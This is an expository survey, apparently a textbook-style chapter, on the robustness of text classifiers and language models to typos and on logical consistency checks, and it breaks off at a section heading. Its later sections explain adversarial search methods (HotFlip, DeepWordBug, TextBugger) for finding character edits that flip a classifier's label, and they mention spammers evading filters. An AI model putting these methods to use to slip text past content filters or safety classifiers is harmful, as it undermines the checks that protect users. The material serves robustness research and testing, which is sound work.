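# Robustness of text classifiers to character-level edits and logical consistency

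## Text classifiers, small edits and logically related inputs

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, has two labels. Sentiment analysis, the task that researchers test most often, sorts film reviews, tweets or customer comments into positive and negative, sometimes with neutral as a third choice. Other classifiers take two texts. In natural language inference (NLI), these are a premise and a hypothesis, and the label shows whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

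The standard measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of held-out examples, kept back from training, that it labels correctly. Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share its quirks, so a classifier that has learned a shortcut can still score well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two film-review classifiers, built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, that correctly labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of the validation sentences containing a negation. They wrote simple negated sentences about air travel, along the lines of "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". BERT got 74.0% of these wrong and RoBERTa 30.2%. The change of topic may explain some of these errors, but hardly most of them.

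Two kinds of test look for failures that accuracy does not reveal. One changes a few characters of a text and checks whether the label stays the same. The other gives the classifier logically related inputs and checks whether its answers are logically consistent.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

One of the two common ways to build a classifier today is to fine-tune a pretrained network such as BERT, which turns a text into vectors of numbers. The developer adds a small layer that converts one summary vector into a score for each label, then trains the whole network further on labelled examples. The classifier outputs all the scores, which convert into probabilities, and predicts the label with the highest probability.

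The alternative is to prompt a large language model (LLM) and skip the training. The prompt lists the permitted labels, tells the model to answer with one of them, and supplies the text. It may also include a few solved examples ("few-shot" prompting). The model then generates a word as its answer. Companies that sell access to their models often return little more than that word, but anyone who runs an open model can also read the probabilities it computes. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, place the text between two pieces of prompt and read the probability that the model gives to each label as its next token. This gives a score for each label, much as with BERT.

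LLMs have not made older fine-tuned classifiers obsolete. Both kinds are in use, and both need testing. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned networks of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which have newer successors. It used macro F1, which is close to accuracy but weights all labels equally. On SST-2, a set of short film-review passages, BERT scored 94.42, Claude 94.41 with solved examples in the prompt, and GPT-4o 90.45. The LLMs led by under two points on longer film reviews, and the fine-tuned networks led by about three on sorting news into four topics. The fine-tuned networks also cost far less per request.

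### One idea behind both tests

Software engineers have long had to test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance, which they call the oracle problem. One way around it is metamorphic testing, in which the tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks a relation between the outputs, without checking whether any single output is right. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, break the procedure into four steps. The tester picks a source input, such as "The movie is good", then transforms it by a stated rule, such as replacing a word with another of the same sentiment, to get "The movie is excellent". The tester then runs the classifier on both inputs and checks the relation, in this case that the two labels agree.

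Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the general form as an implication. For a model $f$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

$P$ is a relation that a person can verify among the inputs, and $Q$ is what must then hold among the answers. Three choices of $P$ and $Q$ cover most of the ground:

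- If $x_2$ is $x_1$ with a typing error, the two labels must be the same.
- If $x_2$ is the negation of a true-or-false statement $x_1$, the two truth values must be opposite.
- If three sentences form a chain, the labels of the three pairs constrain one another.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) illustrate the chain in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* with three sentences about a man named John. In P, he is sitting in a train bound for Berlin. In H, he is on his way to Berlin, and in Z, he is eating lunch in Berlin.

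If a classifier answers that P entails H and that H contradicts Z, it must also answer that P contradicts Z to be consistent, because H is true whenever P is, and Z cannot be true when H is. An NLI model of the time broke this rule on three such sentences. Three pairs with three possible labels each give 27 combinations of answers, and the four rules that Li and colleagues give for such chains exclude six of them.

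When answers break a rule of this kind, at least one of them is wrong. The rule does not reveal which. In the Berlin case the fault could lie with any of the three labels, and finding it takes a human reader or a true label. Li and colleagues accordingly keep two words apart: a prediction is incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, while a set of predictions is inconsistent if it breaks a known rule. Logical consistency, in this sense, is agreement with the rule whether or not the answers are true. (The share of linked inputs on which the answers break the rule is the violation rate.)

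These tests depend on the rule being right for the task, and rules that look safe are often wrong. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, point out that negation reverses a statement's truth value but doesn't change its topic, so a report that a footballer has *not* signed a new contract still belongs under sport. Automatic transformations also go wrong, since a synonym may not fit its sentence and a one-letter edit can turn "not" into "now". *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations for language tasks and applies 36 of them to three LLMs, in 561,297 groups of linked inputs. False alarms, where the relation failed but the model's output was correct, were a major problem.

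### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues turned these ideas into a tool for testing language models, CheckList, and its three test types have become common vocabulary.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple sentences with known labels that test one skill. The tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and fills the slots from word lists to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food". The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment service misclassified 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

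An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that should not affect the label, such as by adding a typo. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one character with its neighbour in tweets to airlines ("thanks" became "thakns"), and counted a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Microsoft's sentiment service failed on 5.6% of the tweets, Google's on 10.2%, Amazon's on 10.4%, BERT on 5.2% and RoBERTa on 3.8%.

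A *directional expectation test* checks that a change to the input moves the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Adding insults like this raised Google's sentiment score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The expected output can also be a specific label. If England is replaced with Turkey in only one of two questions about England's population, a classifier that detects duplicate questions should label them as different.

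Invariance and directional tests need no true labels, so a tester can run them on any unlabeled text. They can also check logical rules. If one question duplicates another, the reverse is also true, yet BERT and RoBERTa changed their answers on 4.4% and 2.2% of pairs, respectively, when the two questions were swapped. If a question duplicates two others, those two also duplicate each other. The models broke this rule more often, at rates of 9.7% and 8.5%. These results are old and are weak evidence of how the commercial services behave today.

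### Counting character edits

"A few characters" needs a precise meaning before anyone can compare results. The usual one is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters that turns one string into another. To compute it, compare the first characters. If they match, drop both and carry on at no cost. If they differ, pay 1 and take the cheapest of the three repairs:

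$$d(S, S') = 1 + \min\{\, d(S_{2:}, S'),\; d(S, S'_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:}, S'_{2:}) \,\}$$

Here $S_{2:}$ is the string $S$ without its first character, and the three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the example of Hello, which is at distance 1 from Helo (delete an l), Hallo and Helloo, and at distance 2 from Haloo (replace the e with an a and the second l with an o). They call a classifier *k*-robust at a text if every string within distance *k* of that text gets the same label.

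People at keyboards make mistakes of a slightly different kind. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, work with four edits, shown here on the word "beautiful":

| Edit | What changes | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | two adjacent characters trade places | beuatiful | 2 |
| Drop | one character disappears | beutiful | 1 |
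| Add | one extra character appears | beauttiful | 1 |
| Neighbouring key | one character gives way to the one beside it on the keyboard | beautidul | 1 |

Swapping two adjacent characters is a single typing mistake, but plain edit distance has no swap operation and counts it as two edits. Pruthi and colleagues count a swap as one edit. To keep the text readable, they don't edit the first or last letter of any word, very common words, or words shorter than four characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count a swap as two edits and allow edits anywhere, including to the spaces between words. A one-character edit can therefore produce different sets of strings in the two papers, and neither set contains the other.

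Edits this small can change a classifier's answer. In an example from Pruthi and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive, but labels it negative when the "o" is dropped from "downbeat". An adversarial example is an altered input like this one that stays within the stated limits and turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

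### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers summarise how a classifier holds up against such edits. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation (a perturbation being any deliberate or accidental change to the text). In the notation of Pruthi and colleagues, with $A(s)$ the set of allowed versions of a sentence $s$ and $y$ its true label,

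$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[C(s') = y]\right].$$

The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the classifier $C$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 only when $C$ is right on every version. A single misspelling that causes an error makes the minimum 0, even if thousands of others are harmless.

Attack success rate starts from the other end. It is the share of *originally correct* inputs for which a search finds an adversarial example. Papers report sometimes one number and sometimes the other, but the conversion is easy:

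$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered texts. For a BERT classifier on SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.43% and an attack success rate of 64.02% when the attacker may make one character edit. The classifier's accuracy under this attack is therefore 0.9243 × 0.3598, or about 33%.

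The true robust accuracy is probably even lower than 33%. The search tries only the most promising positions in each sentence, so it can miss edits that would fool the classifier and count the sentence as robust. Robust accuracy measured with an incomplete search is always an upper bound.

In CheckList, by comparison, one random swap changed the answer of a BERT classifier, also trained on SST-2, on about 5% of tweets. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the texts and the rule for counting a failure differ. But the gap is very large, and most of it presumably comes from choosing the edit instead of drawing it at random. Interpreting a robustness figure therefore requires knowing whether the edits were chosen or random.

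### Why passing is not enough

A classifier that labels every input "positive" is useless, but it passes every invariance test and has an attack success rate of zero because no typing error changes its label.

A constant classifier also passes several of the other tests. It passes the "You are lame." test because its score never rises. An NLI classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies all four of the chain rules of Li and colleagues, because "entailment" every time fits the rules, and "neutral" or "contradiction" every time never meets the condition of any rule. Jang and colleagues score negation tests by requiring two *different* answers, so a constant classifier fails every one. Robust accuracy also detects a constant classifier, because it is measured against true labels. On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the classifier gets 50%, which is chance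 level.

Accuracy doesn't measure consistency either. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with ten examples whose true labels stay the same when the inputs are changed. A classifier gets the last two wrong before the change and the first two wrong after it. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but four of its ten answers changed when none should have. If it had made the same two errors both times, its accuracy would still have been 80%, and no answer would have changed.

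## How a typing error changes what the model reads

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into units called tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up one vector for each number and computes everything else from those vectors. A typing error therefore affects a classifier by changing the tokens, and one wrong letter can change several of them.

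### One error in four kinds of input

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Turkish. The space in *gün sayısı* ("number of days") is typed one letter too late, producing *güns ayısı*.

Older classifiers often used a vocabulary of whole words. *Güns* is not a Turkish word, so such a tokenizer replaces it with the same "unknown" token it uses for rare names and other misspellings, and all its letters are lost. *Ayısı* is arguably worse because it is a real word form (roughly "its bear"). If the vocabulary contains it, the model gets a wrong word that looks normal.

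BERT and nearly all current LLMs use subword tokenizers, which keep common words whole and build everything else from pieces. The best-known way to train one, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from single symbols, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A very common misspelling can get its own token this way. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one trained on edited text. Most misspellings are too rare for that, so the tokenizer splits them into pieces.

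The tokenizer of multilingual BERT splits *güns ayısı* into *gün*, *##s*, *ay* and *##ısı*, where ## marks a piece that continues a word. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer produces *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. In Turkish, *ay* means "moon" or "month" and *ısı* means "heat". Multilingual BERT still receives *gün*, the token for "day", but Llama 3.2 doesn't. The numbers for *gü* and *gün* are no more alike than those of any other two tokens, so the model has to learn any similarity between them from examples.

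With characters as tokens, the phrase is ten tokens long. The error swaps the space and the *s* and leaves the other eight tokens in place. The effect is almost the same with bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding, stores plain Latin letters as one byte each but *ü* and *ı* as two, so the phrase is 13 bytes long, and the error again swaps two of them.

| Unit | What the model receives for *güns ayısı* |
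|---|---|
| Words | "unknown", then *ayısı* or a second "unknown" |
| Subwords (multilingual BERT) | *gün*, *##s*, *ay*, *##ısı* |
| Subwords (Llama 3.2) | *gü*, *ns*, *ay*, *ısı* |
| Characters | 10 characters, 8 of them in their old places |
| Bytes | 13 bytes, 11 of them in their old places |

The drawback of the last two is that they need ten or thirteen tokens where subwords need four, as the same table shows. A word broken into fragments isn't necessarily misread, since the later layers of a model can often put it back together.

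### How far a single edit spreads

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much corrupting a text changes its tokens, using five tokenizers. They corrupted texts at 13 rates between 0 and 0.5 with either character noise, which replaces characters with random ones, or word dropout, which deletes whole words. They then computed the edit distance in tokens between the clean and corrupted texts and divided it by the length of the clean text.

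Deleting words at a rate of 10% gave a distance of 0.09 to 0.11, about as expected from removing a tenth of the text. Replacing characters at the same rate gave 0.66 to 0.86. The ratio of the second distance to the first ranged from 6.2 for the Qwen2.5 tokenizer to 9.8 for the SentencePiece tokenizer of a T5 model, and it fell towards 4 at higher rates, which is why the headline figure is "4 to 10 times".

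Part of that factor arises because a text has several times as many characters as words, so the same rate produces many more character edits than word deletions. At 10%, about four in ten five-letter words contain at least one wrong letter. Replacing a character still changed more tokens per edit than deleting a word, 2.7 to 3.7 compared with 1.0 to 1.7, which is a factor of two or three.

The damage depends on the kind of edit as well as on how much it disturbs the tokens. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed the tokens equally, deleting words moved a model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as changing characters did. This makes sense because a misspelled word keeps most of its letters.

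They tested nine embedding models and 18 LLMs to see how the disturbance affects them. An embedding model turns a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The main test, STS-B, measures how well the similarity of two vectors matches human ratings of how similar the two sentences are. All nine embedding models kept 87% to 89% of their score on unedited text when 10% of the words were deleted, but 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced.

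The models thus lose more to character noise, and they also disagree more about how much they lose. Tao and colleagues measured the disagreement by dividing the standard deviation across models by the mean at each noise level and averaging the results. It was 2.2% for word dropout and 14.2% for character noise. Curve fits gave the same picture. For these models the remaining share of the clean score is roughly

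$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} \approx e^{-k\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate and $\rho(\varepsilon)$ the score at that rate. The decay rate $k$ lay between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models under word dropout, but between 5.68 and 8.70 under character noise.

For the 18 LLMs, which came from nine families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the study compared next-token probabilities after the clean sentence with those after the noisy one. The disagreement between models was smaller here but followed the same pattern, with 2.0% for word dropout and 4.8% for character noise.

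Is the tokenizer really the cause? Three results suggest that it is a large part of it:

- Among embedding models with the same tokenizer, the disagreement under character noise fell from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. These groups are small, and their members share more than a tokenizer, so this is the weakest of the three.
- Damaging the same share of characters in runs of 12 instead of one at a time hits fewer words. The token distance halved, from 0.73 to 0.36, and the disagreement fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.
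- Tao and colleagues gave the same training to three subword models and to CANINE, a model that reads single characters. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the subword models 49% to 55%. Under word dropout all four did about equally well.

The CANINE result is the most direct evidence, though CANINE differs from BERT in both architecture and input. CANINE also lost 30% of its score, so fragmentation can't be the only cause of the drop.

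A classifier's probabilities can change a lot without changing the label it assigns, so a study of classifiers needs the labels, not just similarity scores and next-token probabilities. Tao and colleagues report label accuracy in a smaller experiment on training with noise. They further trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on clean inputs and another on inputs that included character noise, then measured the accuracy (in %) of each on news topics (AG News, four labels) and short film-review passages (SST-2, two labels).

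| Training inputs and task | 0% noise | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, news topics | 76 | 78 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 61 |
| Clean, film reviews | 91 | 88 | 83 | 77 | 71 | 55 |
| Partly noisy, news topics | 72 | 73 | 73 | 72 | 71 | 66 |
| Partly noisy, film reviews | 91 | 89 | 88 | 79 | 77 | 74 |

Classifiers trained on clean text lost no accuracy on topics until more than a fifth of the characters were wrong. Their accuracy on sentiment fell from the start and ended near 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. This is probably because a news item has many words that point to its topic, while a short review may depend on one or two adjectives.

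Noisy training helped greatly with heavily damaged reviews. Tao and colleagues describe accuracy on clean text as essentially unchanged, but on news topics it fell by four points. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, noisy training slightly lowered sentiment accuracy at every noise rate up to 20% and raised it only at 30%.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Comparing CANINE with BERT, or Llama with Qwen, doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer because the models also differ in other ways. Altıntaş and colleagues removed most of these other differences by training 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, mix of training data and starting values, but each with a different existing tokenizer. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice completions, such as the capital of France, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish,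 with altered versions written by native speakers. The test set has about 5,000 items, but they derive from only 40 general questions and a few dozen on mathematics and science.

The score is the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the unaltered questions. This selection of the 14 shows the range. "Noise" covers typing errors, stray or missing spaces, text-scanning errors and look-alike characters. The last column averages over all kinds of alteration, including scientific notation and decorative lettering.

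| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Multilingual BERT | 11 | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 15 | 24 | 26 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 18 | 14 | 21 | 27 |
| Average of all 14 | 11 | 15 | 21 | 24 |

The model using ByT5's byte tokenizer, which has only 259 tokens, lost the least performance on English spelling and grammar errors. It was about average on English noise, and overall it tied with models using three subword tokenizers. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with 32,000 tokens that learned its vocabulary from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this is partly because TokenMonster splits text more consistently. Many tokenizers have one token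 for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front, while TokenMonster treats the two as the same and generally limits the number of ways it can split a word. They can't prove this, since off-the-shelf tokenizers differ in many ways at once. The TokenMonster model also did worse than others on the unaltered questions.

All 14 models trained on about 100 billion tokens, which amounted to 471 gigabytes of text with the Gemma 2 tokenizer but only 100 gigabytes with ByT5, which reads bytes. A model that reads bytes therefore needs almost five times as many steps to train on the same text. Having less training text doesn't seem to explain the differences in robustness. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text, and this changed their accuracy on clean questions but not the pattern of accuracy losses.

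A larger model didn't help much either. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

Decorative Unicode lettering, such as circled or stylised letters, caused the largest drop in performance, 53% on average. With XGLM's tokenizer, the drop was only 11%, because it converts these characters into ordinary letters before splitting the text. The conversion takes little effort, but a model with this tokenizer can no longer receive the special characters as input or produce them.

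### A large model without subwords

The earlier *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, BLT, designed to keep the benefits of reading bytes without the extra steps. BLT groups bytes into "patches" as it reads. A small network predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins wherever the prediction becomes uncertain, often at the start of a word. The large, compute-intensive network runs once per patch. Patches averaged about 4.5 bytes, almost the same as Llama 3's tokens, so BLT with 8 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as a comparison model with the Llama 3 tokenizer.

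The two models were trained on the same data. Pagnoni and colleagues tested them on HellaSwag, a task of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, and added five kinds of noise. They also tested Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much text. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model | Clean | Average of five kinds of noise | 10% of characters dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
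| Llama 3 tokenizer, same data as BLT | 79.1 | 56.9 | 53.8 |
| BLT | 80.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 16 times the data | 80.7 | 64.3 | 57.3 |

Most of BLT's 7.4-point lead over the model with equal training data has little to do with typing errors. Three of the five kinds of noise change capital letters (one of them also puts a space after every character), and another repeats characters up to four times. Only the fifth, dropped characters, resembles ordinary mistyping. BLT led by 4.4 points on that kind, but 1.5 of those points were already present on clean text, which leaves about three points for reading bytes. Pagnoni and colleagues also describe BLT as more robust than Llama 3.1, a subword model with far more training data, but the two models' averages are identical.

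In a separate spelling test, the byte model BLT spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time and the Llama 3 comparison model 1.1%, though Pagnoni and colleagues concede that better prompts might have helped Llama 3. BLT's much better access to letters evidently doesn't give it an equally large advantage on misspelled text.

Models that read characters or bytes handle typing errors better, by a few points in some tests and more in others, but they are still far from immune. They either need many more steps per text or, like BLT, use a more complicated design that hardly any widely used model has adopted.

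### What ordinary typing errors cost in accuracy

Tao and colleagues add much more noise than a normal typist does. Three other studies simulate the mistakes people make when typing, in many languages. Their percentages can't be compared directly, because "10%" can mean one error in every ten words or a change to every tenth character or syllable. All three tested mostly small or medium-sized open models, so their results may be too pessimistic for today's strongest systems.

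Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a simulator of typing errors for 12 languages. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys on each language's keyboard layout, swaps two letters only if different hands type them, puts errors in long words more often, and does not change numbers. Volunteers and paid participants judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with these errors natural, compared with fewer than five out of 15 when the errors did not take the keyboard layout into account.

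They then tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With about one error per ten words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% (the largest Gemma model) and 9.9% (the smallest Gemma model) of their average score. Adding more solved examples to the prompt raised scores but didn't shrink the loss.

The averages cover very different tasks. NLI, the only classic classification task in the set, held up best. Qwen models lost almost nothing with errors in 10% of the words, and OLMo models lost fewer than ten points even with errors in 70% of the words. On school mathematics, Gemma fell from around 48% to 33% with errors in 40% of the words. Solving a mathematics problem takes several steps, which gives a model more opportunities to go wrong than picking one of three labels.

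The effect of typing errors also varies by language. With one error in every ten words, the Gemma models' score in English across all tasks rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5. Qwen's score fell by 17.5% in Bengali, and OLMo's fell by 15.8% in Russian.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters handles realistic, keyboard-like errors better than random ones. With errors in 40% of the words, its accuracy in mathematics was 42.7% with keyboard-like errors and 26.0% with random ones. Its accuracy in NLI was nearly the same for both, at 49.3% and 48.8%. The researchers suggest that models have already seen many human typing errors in their training data.

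Korean letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, so a typing error can change part of a block. Dropping one consonant turns *gamgi*, "a cold", into *gagi*, "going", and a spelling checker that looks at single words will not catch it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) applied five kinds of error to the 35,030 four-choice exam questions of the KMMLU benchmark, at rates from 5% to 25% of the syllables (or of the spaces, for missing spaces).

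The four main models, with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters, scored between 41.9% and 50.5% on clean questions. At the highest error rate, the most harmful kind of error lowered the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE-3.5's score of 47.2% by 10 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the drop erased almost half of the model's lead over guessing. Scrambled syllables lowered the score of the 2.4-billion version less than that of the larger one. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

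Missing spaces did almost no harm. Averaged over all rates, they reduced the larger EXAONE model's accuracy from 47.2% to 46.9%. This is good news for real use, because spacing mistakes are the most common kind. Lee and Lee compared their five kinds of error with a collection of 729,755 real Korean input errors. The five kinds covered 96.2% of them, and about half involved spacing.

A small typing error can do more visible damage in Japanese, because people usually type words in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese script. *Sanka* becomes the characters for "participation", but *sanak* becomes a string of nonsense. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 four-choice questions, both clean and with 10% of the eligible characters or words altered.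 Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions, 56.2% with swapped keystrokes and 54.2% with wrong keys. Accuracy fell further on everyday-knowledge questions, from 84.7% to 73.8% and 73.0% respectively.

Choosing the wrong homophone hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 60.5%. In one question, the software had replaced *genzai* ("currently") with another *genzai* ("original sin"), but the model still correctly named the game console because the question contained enough other information. As with news topics, an error has little effect when the rest of the text makes the answer clear.

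### How many answers change

All these figures are net changes in accuracy, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that typing errors turn a share $a$ of all answers from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{loss of accuracy} = a - b, \qquad \text{answers that changed between right and wrong} = a + b.$$

For the swapped keystrokes in Japanese, $a - b$ is 4.7 points on average. If no wrong answer became right, 4.7% of the answers changed. But 39.1% of the answers were wrong to begin with, and if all of those had become right, 43.8% would have had to become wrong to produce the same loss, so almost 83% would have changed. The truth is surely much closer to the lower limit, but we can't tell how close from the average alone.

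There is good evidence that $b$ isn't zero. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested a version of GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters and extra reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.0% when letters and digits appeared in their wide Japanese form, a net gain of 14 questions out of 384 from a change that adds no information. At least 14 answers must have changed from wrong to right, plus one more for each answer that changed from right to wrong. Gemma's small gain in English may well mask similar changes.

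CheckList's typo test did count changed answers, in both directions, but only for older classifiers and a single slip per tweet.

Tao and colleagues report the closest equivalent of this count for LLMs. When they replaced 10% of characters, the most likely next token stayed the same for more than 60% of sentences in the more robust models and for fewer than half in the less robust ones. Labels should change much less often, because there are only two or three to choose from, compared with tens of thousands of possible next tokens. An invariance test on the same texts would show how often labels change.

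## Searching for the most damaging edit

A random typing error usually doesn't change a classifier's label, but someone who wants to change the label will choose the error deliberately. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of spammers, who have long misspelled words to get past email filters while keeping the message readable. A program can try thousands of spellings, rather than the few a spammer can try by hand, and keep the most damaging one. Researchers have made such programs much better since 2018.

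### How many edits there are

Let $S$ be the original text, $y$ its true label and $\mathcal{S}_k(S)$ the set of all strings within edit distance $k$ of $S$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{S' \in \mathcal{S}_k(S)} \mathcal{L}(f(S'), y),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the classifier $f$ is. Their loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one:

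$$\mathcal{L}(f(S'), y) = \max_{\hat y \neq y} f(S')_{\hat y} - f(S')_y.$$

The loss is negative as long as the classifier is right and reaches zero when a wrong label scores as high as the correct one. Suppose a classifier gives a favourable review 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative", so the loss is −0.90. An edit that shifts the scores to 0.70 and 0.30 raises the loss to −0.40. The label is still "positive", but the search can build on that edit. Someone who sees only the label can't tell which failed edits came closer to changing it.

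To count the possible edits, put an empty slot before every character and one after the last, so that "Hello" becomes "\_H\_e\_l\_l\_o\_". A text of $n$ characters then has $2n+1$ positions. Filling a slot is an insertion, overwriting a character is a replacement, and emptying a character's position is a deletion. With 100 characters and an alphabet of 60, there are 201 positions and 61 things to put in each (any character or nothing), which makes

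$$61 \times 201 = 12{,}261$$

candidates. About 300 of them are duplicates or leave the text as it was. The example is realistic, since the SST-2 film reviews that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used have 214 positions on average.

Trying all 12,261 single-edit versions of one sentence is tedious but possible with a fast classifier. But there are about 150 million ways to make two edits and about $10^{41}$ ways to make ten. The general problem is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the most damaging edits. All practical methods skip some candidates, and they differ mainly in which ones they skip.

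### Estimating the damage from gradients

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, found a way to skip nearly all the trials. Their method is for networks that read single characters. Such a network receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for that character. The calculation that trains a network, called backpropagation, can also show how the loss would respond to a small change in any of these numbers. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the loss changes by approximately

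$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement. The example sentence has 5,900 possible replacements. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because it shifts the remaining letters of the word by one place.

The attack uses a beam search to find combinations of edits. At each step, the search keeps the ten most promising versions of the text, computes new gradients for each and extends them by one edit. For $r$ edits and a beam of width $b$, this takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward runs. Trying every replacement at every step would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward runs, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet.

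The estimate is only approximate because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a letter is a large one. It still worked well enough on the news topics of AG News. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed edits to up to 10% of the characters but rejected any that produced another known word. In more than 90% of cases, they got the classifier to choose a wrong topic with a confidence of at least 0.9. When any wrong answer counted, regardless of confidence, about four edits per hundred characters were enough on average. In one item, about the Soweto township's hundredth birthday, the single edit of "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%.

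People had little trouble with the altered texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave crowd workers 600 news items, half of them with edits that fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the clean items and 85.7% on the edited ones.

HotFlip works only if the attacker has the network's weights, which are needed to compute gradients, and the network reads characters. In a model with a subword tokenizer, changing a letter may replace one token with three others, and the tokens have no derivative with respect to the letter.

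### Ranking the words first

DeepWordBug (2018) and TextBugger (2019) also work without access to the weights. Both first rank the words of a text by their importance to the classifier, typically by comparing its output with and without each word, and then misspell the most important ones. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, DeepWordBug makes a random typing error in an important word, while TextBugger generates several errors and keeps the most damaging.

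This takes very little compute. Ranking the words in a 20-word sentence takes about 20 calls to the classifier, and the edits add only a few more. But both methods rank the words only once, although the first edit may change which word matters most next. They also assume that a typing error does the most harm in the word that contributes most to the label. This is often true, but the tokenizer may split a misspelling of a less important word into tokens that mislead the classifier far more.

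### Trying every plausible typing error

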